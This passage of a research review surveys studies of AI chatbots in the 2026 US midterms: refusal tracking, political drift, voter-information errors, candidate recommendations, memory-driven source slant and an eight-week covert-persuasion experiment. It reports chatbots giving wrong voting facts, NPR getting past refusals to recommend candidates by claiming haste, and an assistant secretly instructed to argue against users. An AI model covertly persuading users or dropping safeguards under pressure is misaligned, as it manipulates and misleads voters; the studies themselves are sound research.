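Shares that must add up to 100 can also mislead. If Biden scores 30, Harris 30 and Trump 40, and Biden's score then drops to 10, Harris's share rises to 37.5 and Trump's to 50, even though their scores haven't changed. The models declined to choose a candidate in over 40% of cases for every trait, so the shares describe only the remaining answers.

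### Refusals on Israel and abortion

Refusals are easier to track than opinions because a program can count them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduced AI Watchman, a system for tracking refusals. Every two weeks, it sends two OpenAI models and the Chinese model DeepSeek 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, with the words "repeat after me" before each page. The researchers chose Wikipedia for its neutral tone and use the same version of each page every time, so changes in the results can't come from changes in the text.

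The system counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I can't repeat" or an error code. If a model replies that a page is too long, the system tries again with a shorter extract. It doesn't count replies as refusals if they summarise the page, stop partway or replace the text with something else. This makes models harder to compare. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, but GPT-5 often offered a summary or a redacted version instead.

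Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, while the war in Gaza and ceasefire negotiations were in the news, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. The rates for GPT-5 and OpenAI's separate moderation filter didn't rise. In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, just as Texas legislators passed a bill that lets private citizens sue people who distribute abortion pills. About a week later, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion reached 30%.

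These percentages come from very few pages. Only two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", made up the rise to 20%. Dai and colleagues therefore sent some requests to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating the page the other 12 times. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although that page had caused no refusals in the regular rounds.

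If a model refuses a page 75% of the time, two single tests of that page will give different results 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), even if the model hasn't changed. Dai and colleagues concluded that abortion refusals probably increased. The repeated requests show that the refusals were real by then, but the researchers had no repeated requests from August for comparison.

Tracking many topics also makes chance matches with the news likely. AI Watchman groups its pages into 52 categories. If each category had a 1% chance of a random jump in each round, the two OpenAI models together would produce about one jump per round, and there is nearly always something in the news to match it. Metaxa helped build the system, and her later account with Engler is more cautious than the original. They describe the changes as possible increases, add that GPT-5's abortion refusals returned to their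 earlier level after a week, and acknowledge that the data can't prove what caused the changes.

### Slow drift and sudden reversals

A longer study found that models' answers stayed generally neutral but drifted slightly to the right. *Changing Tunes* (Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues, 2026) put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The shifts were larger for some topics and models than others, and often coincided with the release of a new version. The models also hedged more over time.

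Drift that coincides with releases probably comes from something the company changed, since a gradual response to the news would be more likely to show up between releases too. The timing doesn't identify which change mattered, because a release can combine newer training text, different post-training and new instructions. The questions came from real changes in regulation, so a newer model's training text may simply have covered rules that an older model's did not. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, similarly found that political biases persisted across GPT updates but changed form.

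Brookings found little sign that mainstream chatbots had become more conservative as politics in Washington changed. Its researchers gave seven chatbots the political compass test and a shorter Pew Research Center quiz, and compared the results with Rozado's from 2024. All the mainstream chatbots except Grok still leaned left. This is compatible with the slight drift reported in *Changing Tunes*, because Brookings asked each question three times and kept the most common answer. A model that went from agreeing 90% of the time to agreeing 70% of the time would usually get the same result.

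Grok had moved clearly to the right on the political compass test, yet Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". Brookings also cites a New York Times comparison of Grok's May and July 2025 versions, which found that its answers had shifted right on more than half of the questions. In July, after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day's version named low birth rates instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more of the quiz questions than Sonnet 4 had, a change that a left–right score doesn't capture.

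Refusals were important in a later comparison of two Grok releases. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used scripted users who revealed their politics while chatting about abortion, asked whether it should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran the script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July, with 50 conversations for each political identity. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

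| | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a position when first asked | 8% of answers or fewer | 34% with strongly liberal users |
| Average position with strongly liberal users | 9.2 | 4.7, falling to 3.9 under pressure |
| Average position with moderately conservative users | 1.9 | 3.58 |
| Average position with strongly conservative users | 0 (two answers only) | 0.83 |
| Average over all users, counting refusals as 5 | 5.10 | 4.72 |

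When pressed hard enough, Grok 3 tended to agree with whoever was asking. Grok 4.3 still leaned towards conservative users but no longer towards liberal ones. The overall average barely changed, because both versions refused most of the time and Grok 3's liberal and conservative answers partly cancelled out. An audit that tracked only the average would have missed a change of about five points in the answers strongly liberal users got.

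The new version's behaviour fits Musk's public statements, but Timoneda says nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended the change. The February conversations were not part of the study's preregistered plan, and nobody can repeat them because Grok 3 is no longer available. The two tests took place five months apart, both months before the midterms, so they don't connect the change to the campaign.

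### Thirty days before the midterms

Most of these studies reached models through programming interfaces for developers. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, used the ordinary chat pages instead. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, he gave the same tasks to Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, and a chatbot from the French company Mistral. The chatbots scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by the last four administrations from −5 to +5, and the benefits of 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. Every request went into a new temporary chat so that earlier conversations couldn't influence the answers.

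The table shows how much the scores for presidential actions typically differed.

| Comparison | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, twice on one day | 0.27–0.55 |
| Same chatbot, consecutive days | 0.08–0.20 more than on one day |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | A further 0.06–0.14, except for Mistral |
| Chatbots from different companies, same day | 0.67–0.88 |

Most of the chatbots therefore drifted slowly, and waiting almost a month usually changed a score less than switching to another company's chatbot. The jump between consecutive days probably came from shuffling the list of actions rather than from politics. Vasilyev shuffled the list every day but used the same order for both of that day's requests. He argues that one more day of news could hardly change a judgement about something a president did months or years earlier. If he had asked only once a day, the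 effect of shuffling would have been easy to mistake for a response to the campaign.

Larger changes came from the services themselves. Vasilyev identified three.

| Chatbot | When it changed | What a user could notice | How its judgements changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days between 18 and 24 September | If asked, it gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January | Rated reforms as less beneficial and less contested, and gave twice as many actions a zero |
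| Mistral | From 27 September | A renamed menu option, and another that disappeared the next day | Average strength of its scores, ignoring the sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 September | Nothing | At the higher effort setting, the share of zero scores rose from 2.5% to 14.3% |

Mistral had announced that it was moving customers to a new service but didn't name the model. Its chatbot stayed more cautious for the rest of the month, and its scores moved closer to the other chatbots' scores. Sonnet's change disappeared and returned within the week, which suggests that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name on some days.

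The Opus episode is the hardest to explain. It ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, but the published instructions for Opus 5 hadn't changed and the model reported the same knowledge cutoff throughout. Vasilyev picked the five unusual days after seeing the results, which may exaggerate how unusual they were, so he also compared all the days before the release with all the days after it. 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

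Anthropic may have been making Opus more neutral for the midterms, as anyone who followed only Opus that week might have concluded, but preparations for the new release could have had the same effect. The study ended three weeks before voting day and included no comparable month without a campaign, so it can't show whether the campaign mattered.

Stable judgements can also be wrong. All five configurations gave the Obama and Biden administrations positive average scores and both Trump administrations negative ones. Vasilyev points out that models trained on similar data may share errors, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

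### Telling the causes apart

At least five things can change an assistant's answers during an election, and several of them can happen in the same week.

| Possible cause | How an audit can test for it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Ask the same question many times on one day | Whether answers varied as much before the change |
| Retrieved news | Run the same model with and without search | Whether the news changed or the search tool did |
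| Model update | Include questions that the event shouldn't affect | Whether an update affected only political answers |
| Changed safeguard | Look for refusals that rise on one topic only | Whether retraining had the same narrow effect |
| The event itself | Compare several companies' assistants, and weeks with no event | Whether the companies changed their assistants because of the event |

The last row is difficult because an event can affect answers by leading the company to change the assistant. If OpenAI did tighten a rule because of the Texas bill, the bill and the safeguard would both be causes, but an audit would record a single jump. Whether a change came from a rule or from training matters for what assistants should learn, because a company can withdraw a rule far more easily than it can undo what a model learned in training.

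None of these audits shows an assistant learning norms from a campaign. A model without search or updates can't learn from that week's arguments, so the unexplained abrupt changes in 2024 must have come from the companies, the researchers' own system or chance. The rightward drift at new releases could partly reflect newer political text, but it could equally reflect deliberate choices in post-training. The audits also included few questions about political norms. Cen and colleagues asked 573 questions, six of them on election integrity, and measured only how much the answers changed.

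Researchers could rule out some explanations by running a fixed, dated version of a model beside the public version. If only the public version changed, the likely cause would be a model update or a new instruction. If both changed on the same day, researchers should first check their own software. This works only while the company keeps the old version available, which xAI did not do with Grok 3. A dated public list of changes to models, instructions, filters and search tools would settle many of the remaining cases, including the Opus episode.

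Without such a list, money limits what outsiders can do. Cen and colleagues spent about $33,500, plus $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google. Dai and colleagues estimate that running AI Watchman weekly for a year would cost $11,000 to $14,000 in fees, and that repeating the requests often enough to measure random variation could multiply this by a hundred. Few universities could afford more than $1 million a year. For an election, asking a few dozen questions many times would probably reveal more than asking thousands once.

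## What assistants told voters in campaign weeks, and how far it moved them

An assistant's answers can stay the same for months and still be wrong. Before the November 2026 midterms, research groups and newsrooms tested whether assistants gave voters correct information and would tell them whom to vote for. Other researchers measured how much a chatbot can shift people's political views.

### Failure rates from 0% to 90%

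Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, tested six models in June 2026 (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). They asked 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and compared the replies with full answers they had written from official sources. In English, 71% of the models' answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were right on the main point but had an omission that could get a ballot rejected or make a voter miss a deadline. The remaining 12% or so were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, twice gave the election date as 4 November. In Spanish, only 55% of answers were accurate and complete.

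In its second round of tests, States United found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search. In the study of seven AI products that Gardner describes, the questions came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the products' answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter.

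For the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for an address in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. Forum AI's study, covered in Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), found the highest failure rate.

| Test | Systems | Questions | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
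|---|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Six models | How to vote in ten states | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% in English, 45% in Spanish |
| States United, second round | ChatGPT and Google's AI search | Voting and candidates, mainly in three states | A stated fact is wrong | 0% |
| Gardner | Seven products | How to vote | A stated fact is wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Six chatbots | A voter guide for one address | Wrong congressional district, if the guide names one | 22% |
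| Forum AI | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | Elections, within a larger set of news questions | Fails on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

These rates can't be ranked because they measure different things. Even within the ISD test, the failure rate for English is 29% if incomplete answers count, 12% if only outdated or wrong answers count, and 6% if only wrong answers count. Forum AI's 90% combines factual errors, bias and problems with sources. Bloomberg reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so more than half of all the answers must have failed only on bias or sources.

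An assistant can also avoid errors by saying less. The chatbots in the Washington Post test gave no congressional district in 48% of their guides. The 22% error rate applies to the rest, so about 11% of all the guides named the wrong district. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong district least often, mainly because they usually left the district out. In the States United test, at least 79 of the 402 answers were bare lists of links from Google, and such lists contain few claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor in the same test were incomplete 88.9% of the time, but States United didn't count omissions as errors.

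The tests also accessed the assistants in different ways. ISD queried five of its six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions and safeguards in the public apps. Anthropic made this objection to the study Gardner describes, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The group behind the study replied that it had compared Claude's answers from the developer interface and the public app and found them similar. ISD also picked states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, where errors were more likely than in the country as a whole.

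Comparing assistants within one test is safer, and ChatGPT was more reliable than Claude in each of three tests. In the ISD test, 89% of ChatGPT's English answers were accurate and complete, against 64% of Claude's. In the study Gardner describes, ChatGPT was wrong or outdated on one voting question in ten and Claude on one in three. Forum AI scored ChatGPT at 91.1% for accuracy and Claude at 58.9%, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. The companies have since released newer models, so the order may have changed.

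Assistants did worse in Spanish than in English in both tests that compared the two languages. In Gardner's figures, 32% of Spanish questions about voting led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

### Correcting a false claim without dismissing the voter

ISD also asked five leading questions about each state, based on false or misleading claims about topics such as noncitizen voting and ballot drop boxes. All six models usually refuted the claims in both languages, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time. Muse Spark neither refuted nor affirmed the claim in 22% of its answers, and Gemini in 18%.

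The marking scheme recorded facts and values separately, so a model could refute the claim and also affirm the concern that seemed to lie behind the question. For example, it could explain that noncitizens very rarely vote and agree that only eligible people should be able to. An assistant that did this during a disputed count would correct the voter's facts without treating the wish for a fair election as foolish.

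These results probably overstate how well the models would do with real users. The researchers sent each question once, with no follow-up, while a real user who believes a rumour may argue back. The claims were also recurring ones, which fact-checkers had had time to examine. Stanford HAI's *Reading today's headlines through AI* describes a two-week test in February 2026 of six chatbots on 2,100 questions about that day's news. Many of the chatbots got over 90% of multiple-choice questions right, but they did much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise, as many questions on election night are likely to.

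### Asking whom to vote for

Some voters want a recommendation as well as facts. Before local elections in the United Kingdom, nearly 5% of voters said they had already used a chatbot to help decide how to vote, according to Tech Policy Press's *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters*. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to use one for the parliamentary election of October 2025.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to help stop a Republican, Spencer Pratt, in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than city council member Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and both Bass and Raman reached the general election. This tactical advice depended on a forecast of how other people would vote, so it could have been wrong even if Claude had described every candidate accurately.

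For McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR tested how firmly assistants refuse to recommend candidates. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, NPR posed as three New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, a conservative opposed to gun regulations, and an independent worried about the cost of living. Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini all declined at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates, but none gave the independent a list.

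People can disagree about whether such a list is a recommendation. Anthropic said that Claude's lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts. A list of the candidates who support abortion rights reports their positions, and voters could get the same information from a website that matches them with parties. But a list headed "vote for these" adds a judgement that one issue should decide the vote. In the independent's case, a chatbot would have to go beyond reporting positions and judge whose policies would work, because every candidate promises to lower the cost of living.

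The Algorithms+Elections Project's test of ChatGPT better shows what happens when nobody presses for an answer. Between 31 October and 3 November, 160 participants in five states with competitive Senate races sent the test questions from their own accounts. In one question, a user who cared most about the cost of living asked whom to support in the Texas Senate race. Among 576 answers to requests for voting advice, the judges found only two outright recommendations, both given with ChatGPT's memory on. The project says its results are preliminary and the numbers may change.

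Two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, judged the slant of the answers. Each judge saw all four answers to a participant's question together, in random order, without knowing which ones had used memory. The researchers then calculated:

memory effect = average gap between memory-on and memory-off answers − average gap between answers in the same setting

The second term is needed because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. If two memory-off answers typically differ by 0.4 points and a memory-on answer differs from a memory-off one by 0.5, memory accounts for only 0.1 points of the difference. The actual effect was 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores usually vary), or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

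Some individual answers changed much more. In one example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The project chose this example to illustrate the effect, so it isn't typical. The average slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources.

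In countries with many parties, an assistant can steer voters without leaning left or right overall. Before the Dutch election, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established voting-advice websites, using made-up voters whose views matched particular parties. In more than half of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first, often even when the voter's views matched a different party. These errors could largely cancel out on a left–right scale, but supporters of smaller and more moderate parties would still get bad advice. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that popular chatbots also favoured certain parties when researchers asked for voting advice in Denmark.

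The campaign group Ekō found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave false or misleading information and recommended candidates before Brazil's 2026 elections. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil*, an AI-written entry in an incident database, says that this violated electoral laws but doesn't cite a specific rule. If a country bans recommending candidates, an assistant can break the law even if its advice is accurate and fits the user's views.

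### How a live dispute gets into an answer

When an assistant searches the web, it turns the user's question into a search query and gets a list of results, usually with a title and a short excerpt for each. It may open some of the pages before it decides which results to use and writes an answer. A political dispute can affect any of these steps.

A voter who repeats an attack line to an assistant can get an answer built from different sources than one who asks what the candidate stands for. The study Gardner describes included questions based on opponents' attacks on Democratic candidates. For these questions, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31%. Partisan outlets also rose, but only to 8.3%.

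When an assistant searches the web, the search engine determines which pages are available to it. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), Damião, Almeida and colleagues questioned two assistants before the 2024 American presidential election. When asked which issues mattered, Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, gave a mix of issues that closely resembled the results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The American part of the study had 77 answers from assistants, so this finding is only suggestive.

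Damião and colleagues also show why neutral results are hard to define. An assistant could mention every party equally often, or in proportion to each party's past votes, polling or news coverage. Equal mentions would help new parties, while mentions based on past votes would favour established ones. Matching news coverage would give the most attention to a party caught in a scandal.

Assistants can repeat errors from the web pages they cite. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district, citing a small site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner told the Washington Post he was "just a guy with a laptop", and corrected the page.

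Models check facts much better when they have good sources. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment that gave models relevant summaries of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best set-up scored 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. However, a model can only retrieve a fact-check after somebody has done one. In the first hours after the polls close, a search may find many copies of a rumour and no investigation of it.

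### The same search results, different users

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested what six recent OpenAI and Anthropic models do with a fixed set of search results. Every model got the same ten articles for each of five questions about the midterms, including whether fraud was likely to play a role in deciding the election. Each set had three articles each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. The order of the articles varied between repetitions.

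Hagar changed only what the model remembered about the user, which was either nothing or a short note. He collected 3,000 answers and scored the first three sources cited in each:

balance = (right-leaning sources − left-leaning sources) / number of sources counted

An answer that cites two left-leaning articles and one centrist one scores −0.67. Without memory, all six models leaned left, with average scores from −0.10 to −0.36. The search results were balanced, so this lean came from which ones the models cited.

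| What the model remembered about the user | Change compared with no memory |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a particular publisher | That publisher was among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
| Is a Republican | Balance moved right by 0.125 |
| Is a Democrat | Balance moved left by 0.035 (not significant) |
| Distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the election | Balance moved right by 0.123, and the false article appeared in 6.3 more answers per 100 |
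| Keeps a houseplant | No detectable change |

Replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one changes the score by two-thirds, so the shift for Republicans equals one such swap in about every five answers. Telling the model that the user was a college professor (an occupation that leans Democratic in the United States) or an estate agent (one that leans Republican) had no clear effect.

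The note about distrust matters most for a disputed election, because the user who was already suspicious of the count was the most likely to get a link to a false story about it. With that note in memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false article in 54% of its answers, up from 24% with no memory. The OpenAI models never cited any of the false articles, perhaps partly because they cited only about three sources per answer, while the Claude models cited six or seven of the ten. A citation isn't an endorsement, since an answer can link to a false story to rebut it.

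Hagar's results differ from those of the Princeton test, in which memory hardly changed the sources, perhaps because the memories were very different. Hagar's models had one clear sentence about the user, while a real ChatGPT account may contain months of recipes and work emails with only hints of the person's politics. Hagar also used his own software to run the models, so the public apps may behave differently. The effect on sources is probably largest for users who have told an assistant plainly which side they are on or which publishers they trust.

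### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

How much this matters depends on whether slanted answers change people's views. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant with web search and the other usual features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

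One group used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks. A second group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The third group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

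Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert persuasion would have changed about 1% of votes and the open conversation about 21%. The uncertainty range for the 1% estimate is −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the true effect of covert persuasion on votes could be zero.

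Covert persuasion was weak partly because basic income rarely came up. Participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid, yet after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to every group's home page, which increased the share to 60%. The assistant still brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

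To estimate the effect on people who did receive the argument, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the share of people the covert instructions had reached:

effect on those reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The mentions were also brief. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose conversations had offered few, but they were no more persuaded.

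The covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose assistant argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people, but more users would notice the bias.

The covert effect can't be compared directly with the Princeton result. Both are in standard deviations, but Velez and colleagues measured differences in people's opinions, while the Princeton researchers measured differences in the slant of answers. Still, an assistant instructed to argue for one side had little effect, so a tenth of a point of slant in an ordinary answer would probably have even less.

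### From basic income to an election

Velez and colleagues picked basic income because few politicians discuss it and most people's views on it are unsettled, which should make them easy to change. Voters tend to have more settled views on candidates in a national election. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue openly for candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

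These effects are large for political persuasion. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth) reports that a brief conversation was about four times as persuasive as a traditional television advertisement. In the Velez experiment, the open conversation about basic income moved people by 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12% of its range. By this rough comparison, American views of the presidential candidates moved about a third as far. If covert persuasion weakened in the same proportion, its effect would fall from about 1.2% of the scale to 0.4%.

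The basic income experiment shows that in ordinary conversations, people seldom give an assistant an opening to discuss a particular policy, and a passing remark persuades them much less than an argument they have sat down to read. Both findings should apply to elections in quiet months. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform were about the midterms, and in a sample from late September, users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude.

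But people raise the subject themselves during a contested event, as Zu found among American users after the 2024 presidential result. An assistant with covert instructions would have many more chances to act on them that week, and users would expect it to discuss the election at length. The conversations would look more like the open ones in these experiments, though after the result people could no longer change their votes.

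Timing may also matter. In the covert group, the effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among people who had a chance for the subject to come up within a day of the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one within a week. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so the difference may have another cause. If the effect does fade, slanted answers just before an election would matter more than the same answers in September.

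We also can't infer much about persuasion after the vote from the basic income findings. Someone may have held firm views of both candidates for years and still have no opinion about a counting delay that began an hour ago. An assistant might influence that person's view of whether the count was fair, or whether the loser should concede, more easily than it could have changed their vote. Neither Velez and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested this. Republicans' trust changed greatly after the 2024 result, which suggests that such beliefs can move quickly, but the change came from winning, not from a chatbot.

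A rough calculation shows how much covert persuasion could affect a result. According to the ISD report, roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily. Suppose a quarter of the 276,605 people who voted for Dan Sullivan or Mary Peltola in Alaska had used the same covertly instructed assistant, and it had changed 1% of their votes. About 690 people would have switched, changing the winner's lead by about 1,380 votes. Peltola won by 12,561. Even if the assistant had changed 3.7% of their votes, the top of the margin of error, the lead would have changed by only about 5,100. The same assistant could still decide a race won by a few hundred votes.

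This calculation assumes that the assistant pushes everyone in the same direction. In the Princeton test, the slant favoured each user's own party, so its effects on the vote would partly cancel out. After a close result, though, an assistant with the same slant might tell the winner's supporters that the count was sound and give the loser's supporters more reasons to doubt it.
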